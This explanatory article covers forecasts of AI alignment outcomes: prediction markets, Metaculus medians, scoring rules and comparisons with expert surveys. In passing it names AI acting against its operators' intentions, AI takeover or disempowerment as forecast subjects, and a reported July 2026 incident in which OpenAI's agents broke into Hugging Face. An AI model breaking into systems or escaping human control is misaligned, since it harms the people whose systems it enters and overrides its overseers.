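# Community forecasts of AI alignment outcomes: base rates, calibration and comparison with outside experts

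## What are community forecasts of AI alignment, and how is a forecast scored?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The gravest worries concern systems more capable than any now in use, which nobody can test yet, so people who argue about the danger tend to use probabilities. One source of these is a community forecast, which combines the judgements of many volunteers, either on a forecasting platform, where each volunteer states a probability, or on a prediction market, where volunteers trade shares that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Other probabilities come from surveys of specialists and from panels of invited forecasters.

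### Which outcome, and by when

A forecast of "5% risk from AI" means little unless we know which event the forecaster meant and by what date. The outcomes fall roughly into four levels.

| Level | What would count | Usual horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incident | A documented case of an AI system acting against the intentions of its user or operator, with or without damage | Months to a few years |
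| Harm event of a stated size | An incident that passes a threshold in the question's wording, say 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Years to a decade or two |
| Global catastrophe | In the main forecasting studies, the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | Decades, often to 2100 |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future | Decades, to 2100 or beyond |

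An existential catastrophe need not be a global one on the definition above, since humanity could lose all say over its future with few deaths. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity might not be existential, because the survivors might be able to recover. A question about catastrophe "caused by AI" may also count cases where somebody uses an obedient AI system to build a weapon. The system has then done what its user intended, so this isn't an alignment failure in the narrow sense. If the question counts such cases, the forecast probability should be higher than the probability of a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

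A question's horizon matters because forecasters learn from feedback. They can check a forecast about next year's incidents when that year ends, but they must wait decades to learn anything about their accuracy from a forecast about extinction by 2100.

### Where the probabilities come from

A share in a prediction market pays a fixed amount if an event happens, and its price changes as people trade. Suppose a share pays $1 and sells for 7 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 12% chance of happening expects to gain 5 cents per share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think 7 cents is too high sell, which pushes it down. This is why people often read a price of 7 cents as a probability of 7%.

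Manifold runs such a market in play money. New users get 500 units of a currency called mana, which they can't convert to cash. They can donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar, according to the EA Forum's *Manifold Markets* page. Users write the questions, and opening one costs 50 mana, which goes into a pool that lets others trade. Manifold says prestige and a sense of progress motivate users to bet carefully, and it cites sports betting and internal markets at firms such as Google as evidence that play-money prices predict outcomes.

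Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Mondaq's *Reading The Tea Leaves* (2026) puts all prediction-market trades in February 2026 at $22.2 billion, up from a little over $2 billion in August 2025. These two exchanges handled $17.9 billion of the February total. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates them in the United States. IBTimes UK's *Trump's CFTC Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets* explains that an exchange can certify a new contract itself and list it without waiting for explicit approval, sometimes the next day. The company therefore decides which questions exist on these exchanges, whereas any user can create one on Manifold.

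Metaculus users enter a probability directly instead of trading. The site publishes a median, called the Community Prediction, that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In an example from Metaculus, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%, while the mean would be 53%. If the lowest forecast were 1% instead of 20%, the median would still be 60%. This keeps a few extreme forecasts from distorting the published number, but it can also hide the fact that a minority has a very different view of AI.

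Someone then has to resolve the question, which means settling it under rules written in advance. On Metaculus, only administrators can do this. They can resolve it as yes or no, declare it ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. Forecasters receive no score for ambiguous or annulled questions. A question about whether an AI system "escaped human control" could easily end up ambiguous or annulled unless its author defines exactly what counts as escape.

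A survey goes to a chosen population, such as researchers who publish on AI or a sample of the public, and respondents typically answer once and receive no score. The organiser of an invited panel picks the members, often pays them, and may have them read each other's reasons and revise their forecasts. Some panels recruit superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that were settled within about a year.

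### Calibration, and telling events apart

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will happen. Good calibration is valuable, but it's easy to overrate.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Bo, predict the same twenty events, ten of which happen. Ana gives every event a 50% chance. Half of them happen, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't indicate which half. Bo gives ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. He gives the other ten a 10% chance, and one of them happens. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Forecast researchers call this ability resolution or discrimination.

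The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities in one number. Write p for the forecast and x for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Over N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − x)²

Lower scores are better. Ana gets 0.25 and Bo gets 0.09. A third forecaster, Cem, gives 80% to every event that happens and 70% to every event that doesn't. He always gives higher probabilities to the events that happen, yet he scores 0.265, slightly worse than Ana, because his probabilities are far from how often the events actually happen.

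A decomposition of the score shows where each of them gains and loses:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the probability a forecaster gives and how often events given that probability happen. Resolution is the average squared distance between those frequencies and the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share r of them resolve yes, it is r(1 − r), which is 0.25 here. Ana's score is 0 − 0 + 0.25, Bo's is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25, and Cem's is 0.265 − 0.25 + 0.25.

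*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes weather forecasts that repeat the historical record for the date. These forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely to be of much use.

The uncertainty term also explains why a Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. Metaculus gives reference scores of 0 for a forecaster who knows every outcome, 0.25 for one who always says 50%, and about 0.33 for one who picks probabilities at random. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster also gets about 0.25 if every event really has a 50% chance, and someone who knows almost nothing can get close to 0 if the events are rare enough. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of forecast situations.

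### What makes a scoring rule proper

If people are scored by the probability they gave to whatever happened, they can score higher by misreporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a die, where the chance of a six is about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% scores 0.83 on each of the five other faces and 0.17 on a six, for an average of 0.72. If she says 5% instead, her average rises to 0.80.

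A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose she believes the probability is q and reports p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She controls only the first term on the right, and it vanishes when p = q.

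The other common rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

Log score = (1/N) × Σ [x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)]

The logarithmic score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so scores nearer zero are better. It is also strictly proper, since differentiating the expected score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with respect to p and setting the result to zero gives p = q. For the die, the average score is −0.45 for the honest forecast of 17%, −0.54 for 5% and −0.50 for 30%.

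Papers use different signs and scales for scores, so their results may not be directly comparable. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature minimises them. Brier's original score sums over both outcomes of a yes-or-no question, so its values are twice those of the version that counts only one outcome.

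Metaculus bases its published scores on the logarithmic rule. Its Baseline score rescales the rule so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Its Peer score is the average difference between one user's log score and everybody else's on the same question, which partly adjusts for the question's difficulty. Both scores are averaged over the whole time a question is open. If a question resolves early, the site fills the remaining time with zeros, which users find odd but which keeps the scores proper. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes on any day but no only at the deadline. If an early yes ended the averaging, users could score better by forecasting nearly 100% at first and dropping later. The question "Will AI cause a global catastrophe before 2100?" could also resolve yes early but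 no only at the deadline.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The rule gives no reason to be honest to someone who cares more about attention than about their score. Proper rules can also differ in how much they penalize an error of a given size.

### Small probabilities

The size of that penalty matters a lot for forecasts of catastrophe, where one group may say 3% and another a fraction of 1%. Suppose 3 of 100 questions resolve yes. One forecaster says 3% for every question and another says 0.38%, an eightfold difference.

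For the 3% forecaster, the squared error is 0.97² = 0.9409 for each event that happens and 0.03² = 0.0009 for each that doesn't. If 3 of 100 events happen, the Brier score is (3 × 0.9409 + 97 × 0.0009)/100 = 0.0291. For the 0.38% forecaster, it is (3 × 0.9924 + 97 × 0.000014)/100 = 0.0298. The logarithmic scores are (3 × −3.507 + 97 × −0.0305)/100 = −0.135 for the 3% forecaster and (3 × −5.573 + 97 × −0.0038)/100 = −0.171 for the 0.38% forecaster.

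| Score | Always 3% | Always 0.38% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.0291 | 0.0298 | 0.0007 |
| Logarithmic (nearer zero is better) | −0.135 | −0.171 | 0.036 |

The Brier score of the 0.38% forecaster is about 2% worse; the logarithmic score is about 27% worse. There is a more concrete way to put the second figure. Added up over all the questions, a log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the entire record, if the questions are independent. The gap over 100 questions is 3.6, which means that the record was about 37 times as probable on the 3% forecasts as on the 0.38% ones. (The 3% forecaster, incidentally, is another Ana, with perfect calibration and no idea which three events will happen. A score of 0.0291 looks superb beside the landmark of 0.25, and all of it is the uncertainty term.)

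The difference arises because the Brier penalty for a wrong probability is (p − q)², which depends on absolute distance, and two small numbers are never far apart. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the truth. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, finds this unacceptable. He gives the example of an event that happens one time in ten, for which one forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. The 0% forecaster gets the better Brier score on average, although that forecast is proved wrong every time the event happens. Under the logarithmic score, the 0% forecaster's score falls to minus infinity the first time it happens. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier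 score altogether.

That seems too strong as a general rule. Serafini and colleagues would choose the score according to the task, and they also report a standing complaint in seismology that likelihood-based scores have no bound, so a few surprising events can dominate a comparison. For forecasts of catastrophe, though, there is a good case for the logarithmic score, since the parties disagree mostly about whether the chance is 3% or 0.38%. Metaculus gives much the same reason for using log scores, which are more sensitive below 10% and above 90%. It avoids infinite penalties by limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. As a result, a user who believes the chance of extinction is one in a million has to enter one in a thousand.

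The gap in the table looks bigger under the logarithmic score partly because that score uses a different scale, so a fairer test compares each gap with the random variation in outcomes. Serafini and colleagues give the variance of a score difference, which this test requires. If the true rate is 3% and the questions are independent, the expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 390 questions under the logarithmic score and about 680 under the Brier score. With only 100 questions, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at most one event happens, in which case the forecaster who always said 0.38% scores better under both rules.

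## What probabilities do forecasting platforms and prediction markets give?

On Metaculus, the median forecast for human extinction from any cause before 2100 is 1%. On Manifold, the market probability that AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 is 14%. The Metaculus figure includes extinction by AI, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Both platforms host many related questions, and the forecasts are often inconsistent even within one platform.

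### Metaculus on extinction and smaller disasters

The 1% comes from a stored copy, from November 2025, of *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), a question by the user jzima. It had about 1,700 forecasters, an unusually large number. Narrower questions had slightly higher medians and far fewer forecasters. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), by lbiii, had a median of 2% with 76 forecasters on 29 October 2025. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), by will_aldred, also had a median of 2% a day earlier, with 142 forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

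A minority of forecasters are very worried, which these low medians don't show. In October 2024, the Metaculus question about extinction five years after AGI had 70 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. At least half of those forecasters gave 1% or less, so the others must have averaged about 25% or more.

The cut-off at 2100 probably doesn't matter much. By November 2025, 71 forecasters had answered a question about when the last human would die if an AI catastrophe caused extinction before 2300. Their median was July 2046, and the upper end of the range was 2084.

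The numbers are much higher for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) its arrival time had these medians in November 2025:

| AGI arrives in | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% |

Forecasters think early AGI is about three times as dangerous as late AGI. The gap was wider earlier in 2025, when the medians for the last two periods were 12% and 8%.

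Metaculus users have also estimated the chances of AI disasters far smaller than a global catastrophe. In 2025 they gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 25% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. For both questions, a disaster counts only if the AI system behaved unexpectedly. It doesn't count if a human ordered it or if it happened because operators negligently failed to monitor the system.

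### The Ragnarök calculation

Since 2018, Metaculus has run a set of linked questions about global catastrophes and their causes, the *Ragnarök Question Series*. The series uses the usual 10% threshold for a catastrophe. Nobody forecasts the chance that AI kills nearly everyone directly. To get it, one multiplies three medians:

P(AI cuts the population by 95%) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(fall of 95% or more, given an AI catastrophe)

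For a catastrophe of any kind, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) stood at 35% in November 2025, with 394 forecasters. The median for AI as the cause was 25% on 21 June 2026, with 468 forecasters. For the severity of an AI catastrophe, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) had a median of 30% in November 2025, with 309 forecasters. That gives

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about a 9% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100

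0.0875 × 0.30 = 0.026, or about a 2.6% chance that AI cuts the population by at least 95%

The 2.6% figure may not be the typical forecaster's view, because a product of medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people forecast the first two steps. One says 10% and 90%, another says 50% and 50%, and the last says 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 50%, so multiplying the medians gives 25%. But multiplying each person's own forecasts gives 9%, 25% and 9%, and the median of those is 9%. The problem is worse on Metaculus, where different people answer each question and many never answer all three.

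Forecasters also disagree widely. Metaculus shows a range around its median of 15% to 67% for a catastrophe of any kind. In January 2025, it showed a range of 15% to 75% for AI being the cause if a catastrophe occurs. A forecaster at the bottom of both ranges would give AI a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and one at the top of both would give it 50%.

The result has fallen a lot since Metaculus showed these medians in about October 2024:

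| | October 2024 | Newest value |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe of any kind by 2100 | 30% | 35% |
| AI is the cause | 37% | 25% |
| An AI catastrophe cuts the population by 95% | 68% | 30% |
| Product | 7.5% | 2.6% |

Most of the drop comes from the severity question. If only its median had changed, the product would have fallen from 7.5% to 3.3%. As a group, forecasters still think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely, but they are much less convinced than before that it would kill nearly everyone. The number of forecasters on the severity question grew by more than a third, so perhaps few individuals changed their minds and the newcomers were more optimistic.

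Severity is also what sets AI apart from other causes in the series. Metaculus has a second way of combining forecasts, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with better track records and corrects for their past miscalibration. On 24 September 2023 it gave these probabilities for the period to 2100:

| Cause | Population falls by at least 10% | Population falls by at least 95% |
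|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Bioengineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | not available |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In these forecasts, AI was about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but more than fifty times as likely to cause a near-extinction. They imply that over half of AI catastrophes would kill almost everyone, compared with about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. Both AI probabilities had roughly doubled since June 2022, when they were 3.06% for catastrophe and 1.56% for near-extinction.

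### Do the Metaculus numbers fit together?

The right-hand column adds up to 3.66%, and the same sum with the ordinary Community Prediction came to 12.16%. These totals are about 12 and 40 times the 0.3% at which the question about extinction before 2100 once stood, so Metaculus users' forecasts seem inconsistent at first sight.

These forecasts are largely compatible, because a 95% fall in population would leave around 400 million people alive, and they might not die out. If the chance of extinction is 0.3% and the chance of near-extinction is 12.16%, about one near-extinction in forty would end in extinction. If the chance of near-extinction is 3.66%, it would be about one in twelve.

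On another Metaculus question, 44 forecasters in November 2025 gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. If we apply that number to the older forecasts, the series implies an extinction probability of 2.7% on the Community Prediction or 0.8% on the Metaculus Prediction, both still above 0.3%. The difference in definitions therefore explains most of the gap, and the remaining factor of about nine (or about three with the performance weights) looks like real incoherence.

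With the newest values, this particular incoherence has nearly disappeared. The 2.6% for AI times 22% is about 0.6%, which is below the 1% for extinction from all causes and leaves some room for other causes. This happened without anyone having to reconcile the questions, because the median for the severity of an AI catastrophe fell and the median for extinction rose.

Other pairs still fit badly:

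- Forecasters give a 2% chance that AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100, but a 1% chance of extinction from any cause. Both can be right only if, in at least half of the cases where AI kills all but a few thousand people, somebody is still alive in 2100. That's possible, but it would be a strange place for the AI to stop.
- They give a 2% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. Set against 1% for extinction before 2100, this requires AGI to have no better than about an even chance of arriving this century. In 2025, Metaculus users gave it about an even chance of arriving before 2030.

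These gaps are small in absolute terms. The site rounds its medians, so 1.4% and 1.6% would appear as 1% and 2%. But the difference between 1% and 2% matters to anyone who wants to use the numbers, because 2% is twice the risk.

The existential risk question seems the most inconsistent with the others. Metaculus users put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives before 2030, but they give only a 2% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. Different definitions might explain the whole gap, since both forecasts can be right if most existential catastrophes leave humans alive but powerless, or kill them slowly. Metaculus users would then have to think AI is far more likely to take over without killing everyone than to kill everyone soon. It seems just as likely that the two questions attract different people. Metaculus doesn't require a user who forecasts on one question to forecast on the others,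 or to make the answers consistent.

### Manifold's prices

James Dillard's page on *Manifold Creator*, a listing of Manifold markets, shows "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" at 14% on 12 June 2026, with 814 traders. In 2025, similar markets for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 had prices of 12% or 13%. Taken literally, these prices imply almost no chance that AI will wipe out humanity between 2060 and 2150 if it hasn't done so by 2060. For extinction by AI before 2030, one market had a price of 13% and another had 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction by AI is very likely, created the 13% market, which had different rules for paying traders.

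A market on extinction from any cause has had a lower price than a market on extinction from AI alone. A commenter on Manifold wasn't surprised and attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more probable than the broader event that includes it.

On a prediction market, unlike on Metaculus, traders can profit from such errors. In 2025, prices on Manifold were 55% for an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 and 56% for one that kills at least 10,000. Any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the second price should not be higher. A trader could buy "yes" on 1,000 deaths for 0.55 mana and "no" on 10,000 deaths for 0.44 mana, a total of 0.99 mana. At least one of these shares must pay 1 mana, so she is certain to make a profit. However, the profit may be only 1% over several years, and each market had fewer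 than 15 traders.

Manifold's markets on larger disasters gave a 32% chance of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, and a 44% chance of a million deaths or $1 trillion in damage before 2070. The first market also counts deliberate misuse of AI, so it isn't purely a forecast about alignment.

Yudkowsky also wrote a Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, which lists rival explanations. An outcome counts as "okay" if humanity gets at least 20% of the value of the best possible future and people now alive don't die or suffer some other awful fate. In a copy of the page from March 2026, with 559 traders, the leading explanations were that fairly simple training on human data produces a kind AI (17%), that ordinary alignment work is easier than Yudkowsky expects (15%) and that AI systems successfully do the alignment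 research (13%). Worldwide coordination to hold off powerful AGI was at 7%.

These prices divide 100% among the explanations on the assumption that the outcome is okay, so their sum doesn't show how likely an okay outcome is. The market would look the same if traders thought the chance of that was 90% or 1%. Yudkowsky warns that splitting an outcome into many stories makes people give it more probability. The individual prices also aren't very stable. A naturally slow path to superintelligence had 18% in Manifold's February 2026 copy, which shows 593 traders, and 8% in the March copy. The March copy shows fewer traders, so it may reflect an older state of the market.

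A smaller version of this market on Manifold, with 25 traders in April 2026, lets people bet on which tags will apply if artificial general intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome. Several tags can apply at once, so the prices don't have to add up to 100%. "Brakes hit" was at 52%, "Alignment relatively easy" at 41% and "Alignment extra hard" at 3%. Traders apparently think that if AGI goes well, it's unlikely to be because people solved an extremely hard alignment problem.

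### How many people stand behind a price

Some of the most striking prices on Manifold come from only a few traders. In a market on when a rogue AI will cause at least 1 million deaths, "Never" had a price of 22% in February 2026, which leaves 78% for such a disaster by 2100. Eight people had traded a total of 338 mana, worth $3.38 at the rate for charity donations. Another market asks what experts will believe was the correct estimate of the danger in 2023, if humanity survives to 2100. It had a price of 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. A set of markets on extinction under various conditions had two traders in May 2026 and prices from 4% to 66%.

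In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov lists several of his own markets and admits that many are illiquid, with too little money in them for prices to respond well to trading. One of his markets, on Manifold, is on which organization or organizations would be primarily responsible for the AI if AI wiped out humanity. In May 2026 it had nine traders, with Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%. Five other candidates, from Meta to a terrorist project, were all at exactly 20%, which suggests that hardly anyone had traded on them.

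More traders would help extinction markets, but perhaps not enough. Scrooge McDuck writes in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that these markets "trade more like opinion polls", because people who bet on extinction can't collect. McDuck opened the Manifold markets on AI death tolls partly to measure the risk in a form that events could prove wrong. Another Manifold market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI will...*, can be settled soon, but it concerns researchers' opinions. In May 2026, its 49 traders gave a 69% chance that the median respondent in the next large survey of AI researchers would put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 5%.

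Some Metaculus questions also have few forecasters. In January 2025, only 30 people had forecast whether a catastrophe from some "other risk" would cut the population by 95%, and Metaculus showed a median of 23.9%. Any total across all the causes in the Ragnarök series includes that number.

### The summer of 2026

The newest dated values are from 12 June 2026 for Manifold and 21 June for Metaculus, so they can't reflect later events. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that by September, researchers at Anthropic were publicly warning that AI could destroy humanity.

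Even with later values, a reaction to the incidents would be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. The Metaculus median for the severity of an AI catastrophe fell from 68% to 57% between about October and December 2024, while the number of forecasters rose only from 226 to 230. A ten-point change after July 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the incidents had changed many people's minds.

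## How do those probabilities compare with the views of outside experts?

Outside experts, meaning specialists whom researchers survey or invite, tend to give higher probabilities of human extinction than Metaculus users do, but lower probabilities that a catastrophe of any kind will kill a tenth of humanity. People who work on AI safety give some of the highest probabilities. These groups have rarely answered the same question, though, so it's best to compare them one outcome at a time.

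### Extinction

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in relevant fields spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade each other. Over four stages, participants wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so on long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say (an intersubjective forecast).

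The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about one-eighth as high. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The discussions hardly narrowed the gap. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since their forecasts couldn't be proved embarrassingly wrong for decades. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the other participants were. The overestimation suggests some bias, but someone who thinks the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

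There are other reasons to treat these numbers with care. Some participants complained afterwards that some forecasters had put in little effort, for example by giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. A few careless answers won't move a median much. The timing is a bigger problem, because participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

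On AI, Metaculus users fall between the tournament's two groups. They give a 2% chance that AI will reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100, which is nearly the same event as extinction. For extinction from any cause, they give 1%, the same as the superforecasters. Manifold's 14% probability that AI will wipe out humanity is far above both groups' medians.

### Extinction or permanent loss of power

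AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. To keep the survey short, each person saw only some of the questions.

The best-known question in the AI Impacts surveys is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date set. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, from 1,321 respondents. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The median was then 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to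 the Hungarian business site Portfolio, and the analysis covered 1,580 respondents.

The median doubled within about a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. The median exaggerates the change because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51 of 100 researchers say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, and it doubles if just two people switch from 5% to 10%. The real survey was close to the point where the median jumps. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. In 2023, the share who did so ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

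Individual researchers' answers differ far more than the results for the two years do. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for the December 2024 survey, so a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. About half gave a number between 1% and 25%, which makes Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything a bit strong, but a policymaker would probably treat a 1% risk very differently from a 25% risk.

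Smaller and more recent surveys have found a similar spread. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University gave between 60% and 80%, while others called the risk low or said that nobody knows enough to give a number. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, a little below the 51% in the much larger AI Impacts survey, although the two surveys asked about different events.

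AI safety leaders are more worried. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

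These numbers are hard to compare with the researchers' 10% for two reasons. The question doesn't mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which at least one respondent had in mind. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One didn't count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer exist. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and wasn't sure that this would be bad.

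The closest Metaculus question is about existential risk from AGI, and it has a separate median for each period in which AGI might arrive. The safety leaders' median date for AGI was 2033, so the relevant median is the one for the 2030s, which is 28%. Metaculus users who answered that question are therefore about as worried as the safety leaders and considerably more worried than AI researchers. On extinction, however, Metaculus users are close to the superforecasters. The earlier puzzle about Metaculus thus affects any comparison with experts, because its users look like optimists or pessimists depending on which of their medians one picks.

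### The death of a tenth of humanity

A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity within five years is easier to define than disempowerment, and several groups have forecast it in nearly the same terms. The newest expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys by the organisation behind the 2022 tournament. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

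The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel forecast the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe of this size under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

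| AI-caused catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Metaculus forecasts imply a probability of about 9% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, which is close to the experts' estimate if progress is rapid. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability at 2.13%, near the experts' figure for slow progress.

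Metaculus users and the superforecasters seem to disagree about how dangerous the century is overall, but very little about the share of that danger they attribute to AI. In the tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. Metaculus users give 35%. They attribute a quarter of that risk to AI, and the superforecasters' medians imply almost the same share (2.13/9, or 24%).

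LEAP's experts attribute more of the risk to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share separately for each respondent, which avoids the problem with multiplying medians that affects Metaculus' series. The median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress. Some respondents said AI would be so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. If they're right, the share "caused by AI" depends partly on how catastrophes are classified. For example, a pandemic that starts with an engineered virus could count as an AI catastrophe or as a biological one.

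The groups also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives 30% for the tournament's experts (6/20), 11% for its superforecasters (1/9) and 3% for Metaculus users (1/35). These ratios are rough, but the low Metaculus ratio is why its users can be the most pessimistic about catastrophe and among the least pessimistic about extinction.

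### Smaller disasters

In the ninth LEAP wave, the median expert also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the median by the same date was only 5%, even under rapid progress. This twelvefold difference within one survey is larger than the eightfold gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters on extinction by AI. Expert probabilities of "AI disaster" depend so heavily on the threshold that they are hard to interpret without it.

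Superforecasters gave 70% and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes, followed by military systems. Both groups gave a 25% chance of such an event by 2031. Metaculus users gave 80% for at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, but their threshold for damage was a hundred times lower. They also had to exclude disasters that a human had ordered. A single bad software failure could cost $1 billion, so it's hard to tell whether Metaculus users disagree with the experts and superforecasters.

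*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much higher threshold for deaths and still reported large probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, according to the Australian trade site IDM, and worked in academia, industry, government and civil society. Over three rounds in late 2025, they rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-point scale of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", includes outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation that can't be measured in money, such as global democratic collapse.

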